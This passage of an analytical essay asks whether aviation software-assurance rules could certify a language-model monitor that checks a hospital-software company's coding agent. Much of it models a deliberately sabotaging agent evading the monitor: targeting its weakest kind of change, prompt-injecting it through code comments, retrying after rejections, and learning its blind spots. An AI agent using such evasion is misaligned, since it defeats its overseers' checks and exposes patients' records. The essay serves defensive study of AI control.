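The code reviewer in the first row and the live monitor in the last may be the same model, and in both jobs the main danger is that it misses something. If the code reviewer misses an error, other reviews and tests may still find it before anyone flies the aircraft, whereas a dangerous command that the live monitor misses will run.

No checks remain after the live monitor, so r is 100% in the formula for escaped errors, N × m × r. N may also be higher than before, because the developer has built the monitored function to a lower level. Only m, the share of errors that the monitor misses, still limits the number that escape. The argument for a lighter level depended on other checks remaining and on a separate process that tries to avoid errors. The safety monitoring rule lets the developer weaken that process and rely on the monitor instead,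 so it makes sense that the monitor needs the evidence that the function no longer has.

Rushby describes a way to calculate the benefit without multiplying two average failure rates. Let p be the probability that the monitored function fails when the system calls on it, and q the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would fail dangerously if it ran long enough. The probability that both fail on the same occasion is then at most p × q. If p and q are both one in a thousand, this is one in a million. The multiplication is valid because a perfect monitor never fails when the function does. Rushby considers useful values of q plausible because a monitor can be very simple. But if a company already knows that its AI monitor misses some harmful actions, q is 1 and the monitor does not lower the bound.

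Other rules in the same documents also give a high level to software that only guards against errors. Some aircraft software can be updated without removing the equipment, and a mechanism checks for corrupted or incomplete updates. RTCA gives that mechanism the level of the most critical function that uses the update, unless the safety assessment justifies something else. Similarly, when an airline may modify some software without the authority's review, the FAA says the barrier that protects the rest of the software from those modifications takes the level of the software it protects. If a tool provides that protection, it goes through tool qualification instead.

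These two rules are also relevant to the company's code review. Aircraft software goes through a long process of testing and approval between a code check and the first flight with passengers, but a change at the company might go live minutes after the monitor passes it, without anyone seeing it first. As written, the criteria still put this monitor at TQL-4 because it reads code before release. In practice, it is the last check before a change reaches a running system, like the update check on an aircraft. If the company can't reverse a bad change before it does serious harm, level A is the more sensible comparison. A staged release would strengthen the case for TQL-4, because engineers could withdraw a change while only a few users had it.

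### Run-time assurance

Aviation has extended safety monitoring to software that developers cannot certify in the usual way, an approach called run-time assurance. Its main standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (2021), developed with uncrewed aircraft in mind. It allows an aircraft to carry a function for which nobody can produce DO-178C evidence, such as a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. The developer may also update that function after the first approval with few changes to the certification.

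The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. A safety monitor watches this function, its effect on the aircraft, or both (ASTM, 2021). If the function isn't working correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function, which may perform less well but has to keep the aircraft safe.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explain how the applicant sets the levels. They wrote while the current edition of the standard was still in draft. The applicant first works out the level that the complex function's job would require. The monitor, the recovery function and the switch between them must then all have that level, but the complex function itself can remain unassured. The group traces the approach to the simplex architecture of 1998, in which a dependable controller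 protects a more capable one.

One of the standard's examples, which came from an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that uses machine learning to improve while it flies. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor hands control to the recovery function. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage it or take the controls.

An applicant must also show that the monitor and the recovery function cover everything the complex function might do. Nagarajan and colleagues describe checking each operating point, such as each combination of speed and altitude. At every point, some monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and some recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer has to build it or forbid the complex function from operating there.

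The company could do the same for its agent by listing the kinds of action the agent can take. Code changes might pass, because the monitor can read them and engineers can restore the previous version. If the agent can delete records that have no backup, those records can't be recovered afterwards, so the company would have to back them up, rely on the monitor to block every such command, or take away the agent's permission to delete.

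Nagarajan and colleagues say that the designer should protect the monitor from corruption by unassured data from the complex function. The working group was still discussing whether that function's output should first go through a component that checks it for consistency. DO-178C now has a similar requirement for software in general. The FAA notes that when a component takes input from one at a lower level, reviewers must confirm that the higher-level component can protect itself from erroneous input. A monitor that compares a speed with a limit may only need to check that the number is plausible, but an AI monitor has to read whatever the agent writes, including text that might mislead it.

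### The doer and the checker in automated driving

Engineers of automated vehicles divide the work in a similar way. A complex component, the doer, decides where the vehicle should go, and a simpler one, the checker, stops it from doing anything unsafe. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed separating the most complex autonomy functions from simpler safety functions. They thought this design made it feasible to use existing software safety methods, although certifying the complex algorithms themselves remained a significant challenge. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) likewise propose that the safety of an autonomous car depend on a small trusted base, consisting of a run-time monitor, the sensor hardware, and the low-level controls and actuators.

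The checker is the simpler component but must have the higher integrity. The coding agent's monitor only partly resembles this checker. It is smaller and less capable than the agent, but it isn't simple in the sense these engineers mean, because nobody can inspect a language model as they would a short program that measures the distance to an obstacle.

*Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes designs that undermine the doer/checker arrangement. In one, the checker steps in only if the doer reports a fault or stops sending a regular signal that it is running. A timer can keep sending that signal after much of the doer's software has crashed, so the vehicle may go on following dangerous commands. In another, the doer can overrule the checker by declaring an action safe. The doer then needs high integrity too, which defeats the purpose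 of the checker. An AI monitor would have a similar weakness if it approved a suspicious command because the agent had added a reassuring explanation.

Designers are tempted to allow such overrides because simple checkers are strict. A checker might require a large distance from every obstacle to simplify its calculations, and so block the vehicle from entering an alley only slightly wider than the vehicle. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that designers must accept this strictness or build a more complex checker, which increases the work they must do to a high standard. The company faces the same choice. It could use a rule that blocks every command affecting patient records, which would be easy to verify but would stop much useful work. A monitor that assesses each command individually would allow more of that work but would be much harder to verify.

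They also offer a test for any design in which only part of the system has to be trustworthy. The designer assumes that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design, and tries to compromise safety in the worst possible way. If it could succeed, the doer is relevant to safety and needs a sufficiently high level of integrity itself. Claiming that this is unlikely in practice requires strong evidence. In vehicle design, the malicious doer is a thought experiment that exposes gaps, but it also describes what a company worried about an attacking model is guarding against, though that model might not know the whole design.

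### When a monitor needs no such level

A company may object that it has only added the monitor to a system that was already safe enough, and the wording of the rule supports this objection. RTCA introduces the three conditions with the phrase "To allow this level reduction", so they are what a developer must meet to build the monitored function to a lower level. A developer who builds the function to level A and then adds a monitor has not asked for a reduction. If every additional monitor had to meet level A, developers would have a reason to leave useful ones out.

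The current ASTM standard for run-time assurance also leaves some flexibility about the level. It requires components to meet the level that a safety assessment sets, and the assessment can take account of other safeguards and of how little harm is possible. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a small cargo aircraft that flies over unpopulated areas. Its monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves the permitted zone, and they describe the risk as low compared with that of certified aircraft.

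Even an additional monitor needs some assurance, because it can also cause failures. Rushby points out that a monitor may raise false alarms. If the company's monitor wrongly blocked an urgent repair while the hospitals' service was down, patients could be harmed. The ordinary rule for software levels covers this case. It sets the level by the worst failure the software could contribute to, which might put the monitor well below Level A.

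The objection therefore depends on whether the other safeguards would be adequate if the monitor caught nothing. DO-178B similarly required that, when a dangerous failure could occur only if more than one component went wrong, at least one of those components have the level of the most severe failure. The FAA lists the paragraph containing this requirement among the text that DO-178C removed from the section on determining software levels. But the safety monitoring rule did not change, and it still requires the monitor to have that level whenever the developer lowers the level of the monitored function.

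If the company expects only ordinary bugs from its agent, it may be able to show that automated tests, staged releases and backups keep the risk acceptable. If it can, the monitor is an extra safeguard and the lighter treatment is reasonable. If the company also wants protection from an agent that deliberately causes harm, it has to consider whether those other safeguards would stop such an agent. The engineers no longer read the changes, and nobody has level A evidence about the agent. Unless another safeguard would stop a deliberate attack, the monitor needs level A.

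## Could a language model meet even the lightest level?

The easiest case for the company is the monitor that reviews code while the engineers continue their own review. It needs only TQL-5, and most of the work at that level comes from the seven objectives for the tool's user in DO-330's Table T-0, which Pothon lists. The user can meet all seven fairly easily for a coding-standard checker, but the last four are hard to meet for a language model.

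| | What the company must do | Prospects for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Establish the need for qualification, and the level | Good |
| 2 | Write the Tool Operational Requirements | Possible, but the content is a problem |
| 3 | Install the tool where it will run | Good on the company's own servers, partial for a hosted model |
| 4 | Verify the quality of those requirements | Poor for "flag sabotage" |
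| 5 | Verify that the installed tool complies with them | Only as a measured rate |
| 6 | Validate that the requirements cover the work the tool takes over | Poor if they are narrow enough to verify |
| 7 | Validate, by running the tool, that it meets every need of the process | Poor, for lack of real sabotage to test on |

### Planning and installation

The company can establish the need for qualification on paper, regardless of what kind of program the tool is. It states what credit it claims for the monitor, why that use falls under criterion 3, and how its own staff will install and check the tool.

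Installation depends on where the model runs. If the company has a copy of the model's parameters, it can put them on its own servers, record the exact version and settings, and confirm later that nothing has changed. With a hosted model, the company installs little more than a connection to an AI laboratory's servers. It can request a particular version, but it has to trust the laboratory to keep that version unchanged and available. TQL-5 also includes some configuration management, and Pothon mentions identifying and archiving the items involved. A company using a hosted model can archive its settings and its prompt, the written instructions it gives the monitor, but not the model itself.

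The installed tool also includes the ordinary code that sends each change to the model and interprets the answer. That code has to block a change if the answer is missing or garbled. Otherwise the monitor will have the same fault as NuBuild, which accepted any program when its prover crashed.

### Writing the operational requirements

Under the FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for DO-178B, a verification tool's operational requirements should state the specific functions that the qualification tests will verify, the environment the tool runs in, and anything else a user needs to install or operate it. The FAA also suggests including an analysis of what the tool will not do and how the project will cover the gap, for example with extra test cases.

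Two of the seven objectives concern the quality of this document. One is that the requirements are "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent". DO-330 leaves verifiability out of the matching activity, but the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) confirms that it is part of the objective. The other, explained in the Forum's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), is that the requirements are sufficient and correct to cover the process that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates.

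A requirement for a conventional checker can take the form "detect error X whenever the code for element Y is not exactly Z". For example, the checker must report any switch statement (code that chooses between several courses of action) that has no default branch for unexpected values. Any engineer can decide whether a statement breaks this rule. A tester can write one statement that breaks it and one that doesn't, and the tool's result for each is either right or wrong.

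The same form doesn't work for "flag sabotage". There is no Z, because nobody has written down the correct code for each change. If somebody had, the company could use that code and would need neither the agent nor the monitor. There may be no single Y either, because the sabotage could span several changes that each look harmless alone. One change could add an option that sends error reports to an outside address, and another, weeks later, could put patients' names in those reports.

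X is also missing, because sabotage depends on purpose, which the code may not reveal. Suppose the agent extends the idle logout time from 15 minutes to eight hours. Nurses tired of logging in may have asked for this, or the agent may be deliberately leaving hospital terminals open to anyone who walks past. The monitor can't tell which from the changed line alone.

The company could instead define sabotage by its effects, as any change that could expose patient data, destroy records or disable a security check, unless the task called for it. Reviewers could apply this definition more consistently. But "could expose" covers every route by which data might leak, so no tester can say when the test cases are complete, and competent reviewers will sometimes disagree about what a task called for.

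A narrower requirement would be to flag any change that adds a connection to an address outside an approved list. This is specific enough for testers to verify, but an ordinary program could do the same check faster and more reliably. The agent could also still send patient data to an approved address, such as a logging service that hundreds of employees can read. The narrow requirement is therefore adequate if the company claims credit only for checking addresses, but not if it claims credit for detecting sabotage. Requirements become harder to verify as they cover more of the reviewers' work.

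Another option is to define the task by examples, such as flagging at least 99% of the harmful changes in a collection that engineers have labelled. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same approach for a function that finds runways in camera images. Text cannot describe every way a runway might look in all weather and light, so developers use millions of images to complete the requirements. They then have to describe the function's operating conditions and show that the images represent them.

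Developers of a runway-detection system who lack images taken in rain at dusk can collect some, but the company has no similar source of examples of sabotage by its agent. It would have to use engineers or another model to create harmful changes, and nobody knows how closely these would resemble the changes an attacking model would make.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) suggests applying aviation's discipline to the document that instructs an AI system instead of to the system itself. A prompt is fixed text, so people can check whether it defines success, limits the scope of the task and explains how to verify the result. This would probably improve the monitor's prompt and make its gaps easier to see, but it wouldn't show that the model follows the prompt.

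### Testing the installed monitor

A conventional checker applies the same rule everywhere. If it reports one switch statement without a default, it will very likely report the next one, so a few tests for each rule provide a lot of evidence. A language model has no written rule connecting one case with another, so testers have to treat its results as a statistical sample. If the monitor flags all 300 harmful changes drawn at random from a large collection, testers can be 95% confident that it would miss less than about 1% of the collection. Lowering that figure to 0.1% would require about 3,000 changes without a miss. Neither figure applies to kinds of sabotage that the collection doesn't contain.

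The FAA's 2003 order also says that a verification tool's unused features should not adversely affect the features the applicant does use. Engineers can often show this for a conventional tool by switching the unused features off, but a language model's abilities all share the same parameters. The company needs the monitor to assess code, but the model can also follow instructions, and it might follow one that the agent has put in a code comment. The company can't simply remove this ability, because the monitor uses it to follow the company's own prompt.

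For the final objective, the company has to run the monitor in its real setting and show that it meets every need of the process. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1004 Clarification of developer-TOR* (2018) describes how this works for off-the-shelf tools. The vendor writes requirements based on assumptions about its customers' needs. Each customer then adds any requirements of its own and a set of representative use cases, from which it develops the validation tests.

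The company could collect such cases by running the monitor beside the engineers for three months without acting on its verdicts. DO-178B accepted a trial period as a way to show that a tool met its requirements. The trial would give a good estimate of how often the monitor flags harmless changes, since nearly all the changes would be harmless. It would reveal little about how often the monitor misses sabotage, because there might be no sabotage in those three months, and nobody would know about any that both the monitor and the engineers missed.

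### Known problems

DO-330 also requires users of tools at every level, including TQL-5, to analyse whether a tool's known problems could affect the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult without data from the vendor, but the committee wanted users to find limitations that might reduce the credit they could claim. DO-178C has a similar rule for tools in a development environment, which the FAA lists as an addition to DO-178B.

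The known problems of a conventional checker usually have clear limits. If a checker overlooks missing defaults inside macros, for example, engineers can review the macros by hand. Language models' known problems are mostly tendencies. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) warns that models lose track of key information in very long inputs and that they are good at convincing people that their output is correct.

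The company could split long changes into shorter pieces, but the monitor might then miss harm that depends on several pieces together. The company also cannot exclude the affected inputs the way it could exclude macros, because the length at which the problem begins is unknown. An analysis that accounted for these limits would reduce the credit, as the committee intended, and might leave very little.

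### Determinism

DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. Under a strict reading, the same input must always produce exactly the same output. In a 2003 order, the FAA said this reading was often too restrictive. It counted a tool as deterministic if the user could show that every possible variation of the output from a given input was correct. One example was a diagram editor whose output depended partly on the order of entries in its internal tables, which the user could not control. The FAA kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final program on the aircraft.

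The FAA's successor to the order, *Order 8110.49A*, dropped the chapter containing this interpretation. DO-178C had already replaced the sections on tools, and the FAA's guide to the changes does not mention determinism in its entries for those sections. The nearest equivalent in Table T-0 is the objective that the installed tool complies with its operational requirements. This objective resembles the FAA's wider reading, since the output may vary as long as it always complies.

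Under the wider reading, the monitor could word its explanations differently each time, but it would have to give the same verdict on the same change, because "pass" and "block" cannot both be correct.

Sampling is one cause of varying verdicts. A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from the likely ones, so it may respond differently to identical inputs, as Zietsman notes. The company can turn sampling off by having the model always choose the most likely piece. Small differences may remain because processors don't always add numbers in the same order, but careful engineering can remove these too. The monitor would then satisfy even the strict reading of determinism. But it would not necessarily be more accurate, and if it missed a harmful change once, it would miss the same change every time.

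Language models can also be sensitive to small changes in the input. Vidot and colleagues define adversarial robustness as an algorithm's ability to give the same output when its input varies within some region. A typical coding-standard checker is robust to many variations because it ignores comments and layout when applying most of its rules. A language model processes all of the text, so a new comment or a renamed variable can change its verdict.

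No setting can switch this sensitivity off, because the monitor needs some of it to detect small differences that matter. For example, a single character can determine whether a program checks a password correctly. Developers can train a model to ignore irrelevant differences, but they can't test every variation. A model's correct verdict on one version of a change is therefore weaker evidence that it will judge near-copies correctly than a conventional checker's verdict would be.

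### When the model changes

DO-330 distinguishes three cases for reusing a qualified tool. If the version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same, and the new use needs no higher level, the qualification still holds. If only the environment changes, for example to a new workstation, the user can assess the effect without the tool's developer. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis has to identify what to verify again. Zietsman emphasises that the applicant has to show that the old evidence still applies.

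When the vendor of a conventional checker changes one rule, the user can focus retesting on that rule and anything connected with it. A retrained language model may differ in most of its parameters, and nobody can trace which verdicts this will affect, so the user has to repeat all the tests. This may take little effort at TQL-5, where the evidence consists mainly of tests that a computer can run overnight. But if the new model's training data included the old test cases, the user also needs new ones.

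Editing the monitor's prompt also calls for new validation, because one new sentence can alter verdicts on unrelated code changes. Replacing the coding agent may require new validation even if the monitor stays the same, because the company chose its representative use cases from the old agent's work. A new agent may write longer changes or hide harm in different ways.

### Aviation's guidance on machine learning

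Aviation bodies have so far concentrated on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, not on AI models used as tools. EASA's *Concept Paper* (second issue, March 2024) sets out a framework for AI trustworthiness and gives guidance for Level 1 applications, in which AI assists people, and Level 2 applications, in which it works in a team with them. EASA has since proposed formal guidance on AI trustworthiness in a notice, NPA 2025-07.

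Industry's main project is a standard for developing systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, calls it ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) describes the seventh draft, which excludes information security and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only for software up to level C.

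The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second issue of the document is meant to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The standard will not fit the company's monitor even after publication. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and many also go through reinforcement learning. If the monitor blocks actions live in a service comparable to level A software, it is above the draft's limit. An attacking model is also closer to a security threat than to an ordinary fault. The committee's method may still be useful, because it uses performance thresholds and accepted error rates. If authorities accept such thresholds for software on an aircraft, they may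 more readily accept them in a tool's operational requirements.

### What engineers say about AI tools

Engineers who have considered AI models as tools mostly want a person to check the output. Olivier Charrier of Wind River, an embedded software company, spoke in June 2026 at a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Charrier's slides, *AI-Based Tooling* (2026), are marked as work in progress. They argue that AI results are probabilistic and so fit badly with a qualification process built on predictability. Charrier concludes that until the qualification standard is updated, "we need a human in the loop".

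Charrier also asks how the AI was trained, whether anyone can explain its decisions, and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives. TQL-5 doesn't require answers to the first two questions. False negatives matter most for a monitor because they are the harmful changes it lets through.

Seres, whose company sells an AI tool for checking development work, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres proposes instead to label everything an AI model produces and record whether a person has reviewed it. In one example, a model writes a test for a piece of code and gets the expected answer by running that same code, so the test can never fail. A reviewer who reads the test can spot the mistake. When a monitor approves a harmful change, a reviewer has only the change itself to examine.

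In the SAE paper *Culture Clashes* (April 2026), Thomas and Wagner classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, its impact and how well people can observe its output. They expect substantial benefits but also a significant development risk without suitable safeguards, and they warn against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. A monitor that approves changes on its own would be a high-risk use by all three measures.

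### The case for treating the model as a black box

A more hopeful argument is that TQL-5 treats every tool as a black box, so it should not matter that nobody can fully inspect a language model.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) make a similar argument about software on the aircraft in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. At stricter levels, DO-178C requires tracing a neural network's parameters to the functions they serve, which nobody can do. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the software's low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so they conclude that a network can meet every objective at that level.

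Their method still requires developers to state in ordinary text what the network should do and to test it against that text. The company can't do this for sabotage. If nobody looks inside the tool, all the evidence must come from the requirements and the tests. Level D also assumes that a failure would have mild consequences, but a TQL-5 checker may work on level A software.

A supporter of the monitor could reply that nobody gave the engineers a verifiable definition of sabotage either, and the company trusted their reviews. The company could therefore test the engineers and the monitor on the same harmful changes, and require the monitor to miss no more than the engineers do in each category. This is a reasonable standard, and probably the best available, but the result would still depend on who invented the harmful changes.

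A language model has a better chance of reaching TQL-5 in a job where people agree on the right answers and real examples are plentiful. For instance, it might check that every error message tells the nurse what to do next. A conventional checker can't do that, and the company could collect thousands of real messages to test the model on.

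## Does the argument hold when an attacker chooses the errors?

Even if the company's monitor reached TQL-5 and the company knew its average miss rate, the argument for the lighter level would still depend on its five premises. All five are most plausible when errors are unintentional.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety risks from security risks. Safety work mostly concerns accidents, whose causes are fairly stable, so a large enough sample usually gives a reasonable estimate of how likely they are. Security work concerns adversaries, who look for the weakest point in a defence and change their methods when the defence changes. An attacker who controls the trigger for a one-in-a-million accidental failure may be able to cause it every time. If the coding agent becomes an attacker, the company has a security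 problem, even though the monitor and its test results have not changed.

### Errors that someone intends

The first premise is that errors arise in a separate process designed to avoid them. Aircraft programmers follow standards and check their own work, which keeps N, the number of errors, low. An attacking model tries to insert a particular error. It might carefully avoid ordinary bugs, so the company would learn nothing about sabotage from a low bug count.

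The attacker may need only one success. At the earlier miss rates of 5% for the checker and 20% for the later checks, a single deliberate error would have a 1% chance of escaping. That may be too high, because the attacker chose the error for the harm it does, while most accidental errors do little harm. The miss rates also may not apply to deliberate errors.

### Average and worst-case miss rates

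They do not apply if the second premise fails, which is that what the tool misses is unrelated to which errors arise. To see why, divide the errors into kinds. Let p_i be the share of all errors that are of kind i, and m_i the share of that kind that the monitor misses. For accidents:

average miss rate = sum of p_i × m_i over all kinds

*Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) uses a similar sum for a defender who positions detectors around a network. The expected number of undetected attacks is the sum, over all the network's components, of the probability that the attacker targets a component and the defender misses the attack. In that game the attacker decides how likely each component is to be a target. An attacking model likewise decides the p_i. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so the attacker does best by putting all the weight on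 the kind that the monitor handles worst:

worst-case miss rate = the largest m_i

Suppose there are twenty equally common kinds of harmful change, and the monitor misses 1% of each of the first nineteen kinds and all of the twentieth. The average miss rate is (19 × 1% + 100%) / 20 = 5.95%, but an attacker who knows about the twentieth kind can get past the monitor every time by making only that kind of change.

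How often the weak kind occurs by accident makes no difference to this attacker. If it made up only one accidental error in a thousand, and the monitor missed 1% of everything else, the average miss rate would fall to 1.1%, but the worst case would still be 100%. Suppose the company can afford either to halve the miss rate on all the common kinds or to bring the rare kind down to 1%. The first option is better against accidents, because it cuts the average to 0.6% and the second cuts it only to 1.0%. But the first does nothing against an informed attacker, while the second reduces the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 1%. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast in how to divide a limited budget among sites. The best policy against chance concentrates money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads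 it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists three possible aims for AI agents that respond to monitoring: avoiding detection, gaining some reward subject to the risk of detection, and doing the greatest possible harm. An attacker with the last aim would weigh the monitor's miss rate for each kind of change by the harm that change could do. A monitor that always misses misleading variable names but nearly always catches leaks of patient data gives such an attacker little opportunity to do harm.

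The worst-case figure also depends on how finely the company divides the kinds. A 1% miss rate could mean that the monitor's verdicts vary from run to run, so it has a 1% chance of missing any change of that kind. It could also mean that the monitor always misses one variant in a hundred and always catches the rest. Both give the same test results, but in the second case an attacker who finds a missed variant succeeds every time. The largest m_i the company measures is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case.

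### Overlapping weak spots

The third premise is that other checks remain and may catch what the tool misses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the covariance formula for combined checks to intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of an attack on a computer system. They recommend measuring each detector on each category of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks and an average would not show where two detectors share a weakness.

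Suppose the company adds a second check to the monitor in the example. The second check also misses 1% of the errors in each of nineteen kinds and all the errors of one kind. Assume that the two checks' misses are independent within each kind.

| Checks in use | Accidents that escape | Success rate of an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 5.95% | 100% |
| Monitor and a second check with the same weak kind | 5.0% | 100% |
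| Monitor and a second check with a different weak kind | 0.11% | 1% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates would give 0.35% for both pairs of checks, which is wrong for accidental errors and doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed. An informed attacker chooses the kind of error with the largest product of the two miss rates. If the two checks are weak on different kinds, the attacker's best option is a kind that one check is weak on and the other misses 1% of the time.

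Littlewood and Strigini call the better arrangement tailored diversity, in which each layer of defence is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Once the engineers stop reading changes, the company has only automated tests and a staged release, which mainly detect visible service failures, and a slow leak of records would not cause one. The agent can probably also run the tests, as coding agents normally do, so it would have the results before submitting a change.

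### A monitor that reads the attacker's text

The fourth premise, that the tool cannot alter the product, still holds literally because the monitor writes no code. But the agent writes the text that the monitor reads, so it can influence the monitor. Qi and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which attackers manipulate a language model's input so that its output harms the system that uses the model. Here the harmful output would be a "pass" verdict.

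When an attacker chooses the errors, the monitor's miss rates are no longer fixed. The attacker chooses both the kind of harm and the words around it, so the worst case is the highest miss rate across all combinations of the two. A test made up of plainly written harmful changes does not measure that rate.

This premise also helped ensure that a failed checker would leave the developer no worse off than having no checker. That assumes the other checks work as well as they would without it. Suppose the engineers still review every change but read the monitor's summary first. If the agent's comments lead the monitor to describe a harmful change as routine maintenance, the engineers may review the change less carefully than they would have without a monitor. The monitor's failure then raises r, the share of errors that the remaining checks miss.

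### Comparison with the engineers

The last premise is that the tool is at least as dependable as the activity it replaces. The company could compare the monitor with its engineers on past bugs, but nearly all of those were accidents. The two could do equally well on accidental bugs and still differ greatly at catching errors an attacker chose.

Suppose ten engineers share the reviewing. Each misses every harmful change of one kind out of twenty, a different kind for each engineer, and 1% of all other harmful changes. Every engineer's average miss rate is then 5.95%, the same as the monitor's. If the company assigns reviewers at random, the attacker cannot choose who will review its change. At most one engineer in ten always misses the kind it picks, so its chance of success is at most about 11% (10% × 100% + 90% × 1%). Against the monitor, the attacker can succeed every time by picking the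 kind the monitor always misses, because the monitor reviews every change.

Real engineers probably share some blind spots, and tired reviewers might do much worse than this. The monitor could be better than they are at catching both deliberate and accidental errors.

### When the attacker does not know the weak spots

A defender of the lighter level can reply that a weak spot is useful only to an attacker who knows about it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. They are answering the objection, made by some security engineers, that an attacker knows what it is doing. If an attacking model picks one of the twenty kinds at random, its chance of success on one try is the average, about 6%. Its choice is then unrelated to what the monitor misses, so the second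 premise holds again.

This reply holds only if the attacking agent guesses no better than chance. If the agent can narrow the weak kind down to five candidates, its chance of success rises to 21%. It might do this without seeing the monitor. For example, if both models learned from similar text, the monitor may miss the same changes that the agent would find hard to recognise as harmful. The company may also help by sending the agent the monitor's reasons for each rejection, which are useful for fixing ordinary bugs.

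Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show why a defender should consider what an attacker could find out before acting. In one of their hypothetical cases, both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one attack or to 200,000 for each. A conventional analysis predicts attack B, so the defender spends the whole budget on B. But if the attacker can learn in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it will not, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

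They advise listing the probability estimates that the attacker might form and choosing the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss. For the company, this means planning for the best-informed attacker that its arrangements allow. If the monitor is a public model that the agent could have studied, that attacker may know the monitor's weak spots very well.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* explains why it is difficult for a company to find and repair the weak spots in a large system before an attacker finds one. In its example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is only about a 1% chance that these include the attacker's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, but those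 figures would need ten times as much testing.) The defender does better if one repair removes many bugs, or if the part that matters for security is small enough to search thoroughly. Nobody knows how many weak spots a language model has, and retraining might remove a whole class of them or introduce new ones.

An evaluator can also ask what a particular agent would do, instead of what the best attacker could do. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) does this for a coding agent whose monitor reads its full record after each task. It aims to estimate the probability that, if a developer deployed the agent, the monitor would fail to flag the record containing the agent's first dangerous action. Earlier work, including some by the same team, measured how well the agent could subvert safety measures if it were trying to, as a conservative upper bound. In the formula,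 the forward-looking estimate uses the p_i that the agent would really produce. This estimate could be far below the worst case, but to calculate it the company needs to know how the agent would choose its attacks, probably before the company has seen any.

### When one detection ends the attempt

The 6% chance for a random guess applies to a single try. If the company only rejects a bad change and lets the agent carry on, the agent can try again. Over 20 independent random tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0595)^20, or about 71%. An attacker that remembers what the monitor has blocked can try each kind of bad change once, which guarantees success within 20 tries and takes about ten on average.

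Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measure the security of encrypted control signals by the number of attempts an attacker must make. Requiring more attempts lowers the attacker's chance of success within a given time and may persuade the attacker to give up. They contrast an attacker who searches blindly for the right key with one who already knows of a serious hidden flaw and needs very little effort. An attacker who knew of such a flaw in the company's monitor would need one try instead of ten.

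If the first detection ends the attempt, the blind attacker's chance falls back to 6%. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) makes this assumption about an inspector who has a limited number of visits in which to catch a violation. It suits arms control and other settings where a known violator is watched much more closely afterwards. For the assumption to hold at the company, somebody has to recognise that the blocked change was deliberate. Coding agents often have changes rejected, and a clever attack may look like an ordinary mistake. The company must also stop every copy of the agent, or another copy can try again.

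The prospect of detection may also deter the attack. Game theorists have studied this question since the arms control debates of the 1960s. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the inspected party to obey the rules, assuming that any violation would be strategic. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, this happens when the expected gain from a violation is smaller than the gain from behaving legally.

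Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, G what the attacker gains if it does, and L what it loses if the monitor catches it, both compared with behaving well. The attack is not worthwhile if s × G is less than (1 − s) × L, so L must be greater than G × s / (1 − s). The loss needed for deterrence depends heavily on what the attacker knows:

| Kinds the attacker has narrowed the weak spot down to | Chance of success on one try | Loss needed to deter it |
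|---|---|---|
| 20 (no knowledge) | 6% | 6% of the gain |
| 10 | 11% | 12% of the gain |
| 5 | 21% | 26% of the gain |
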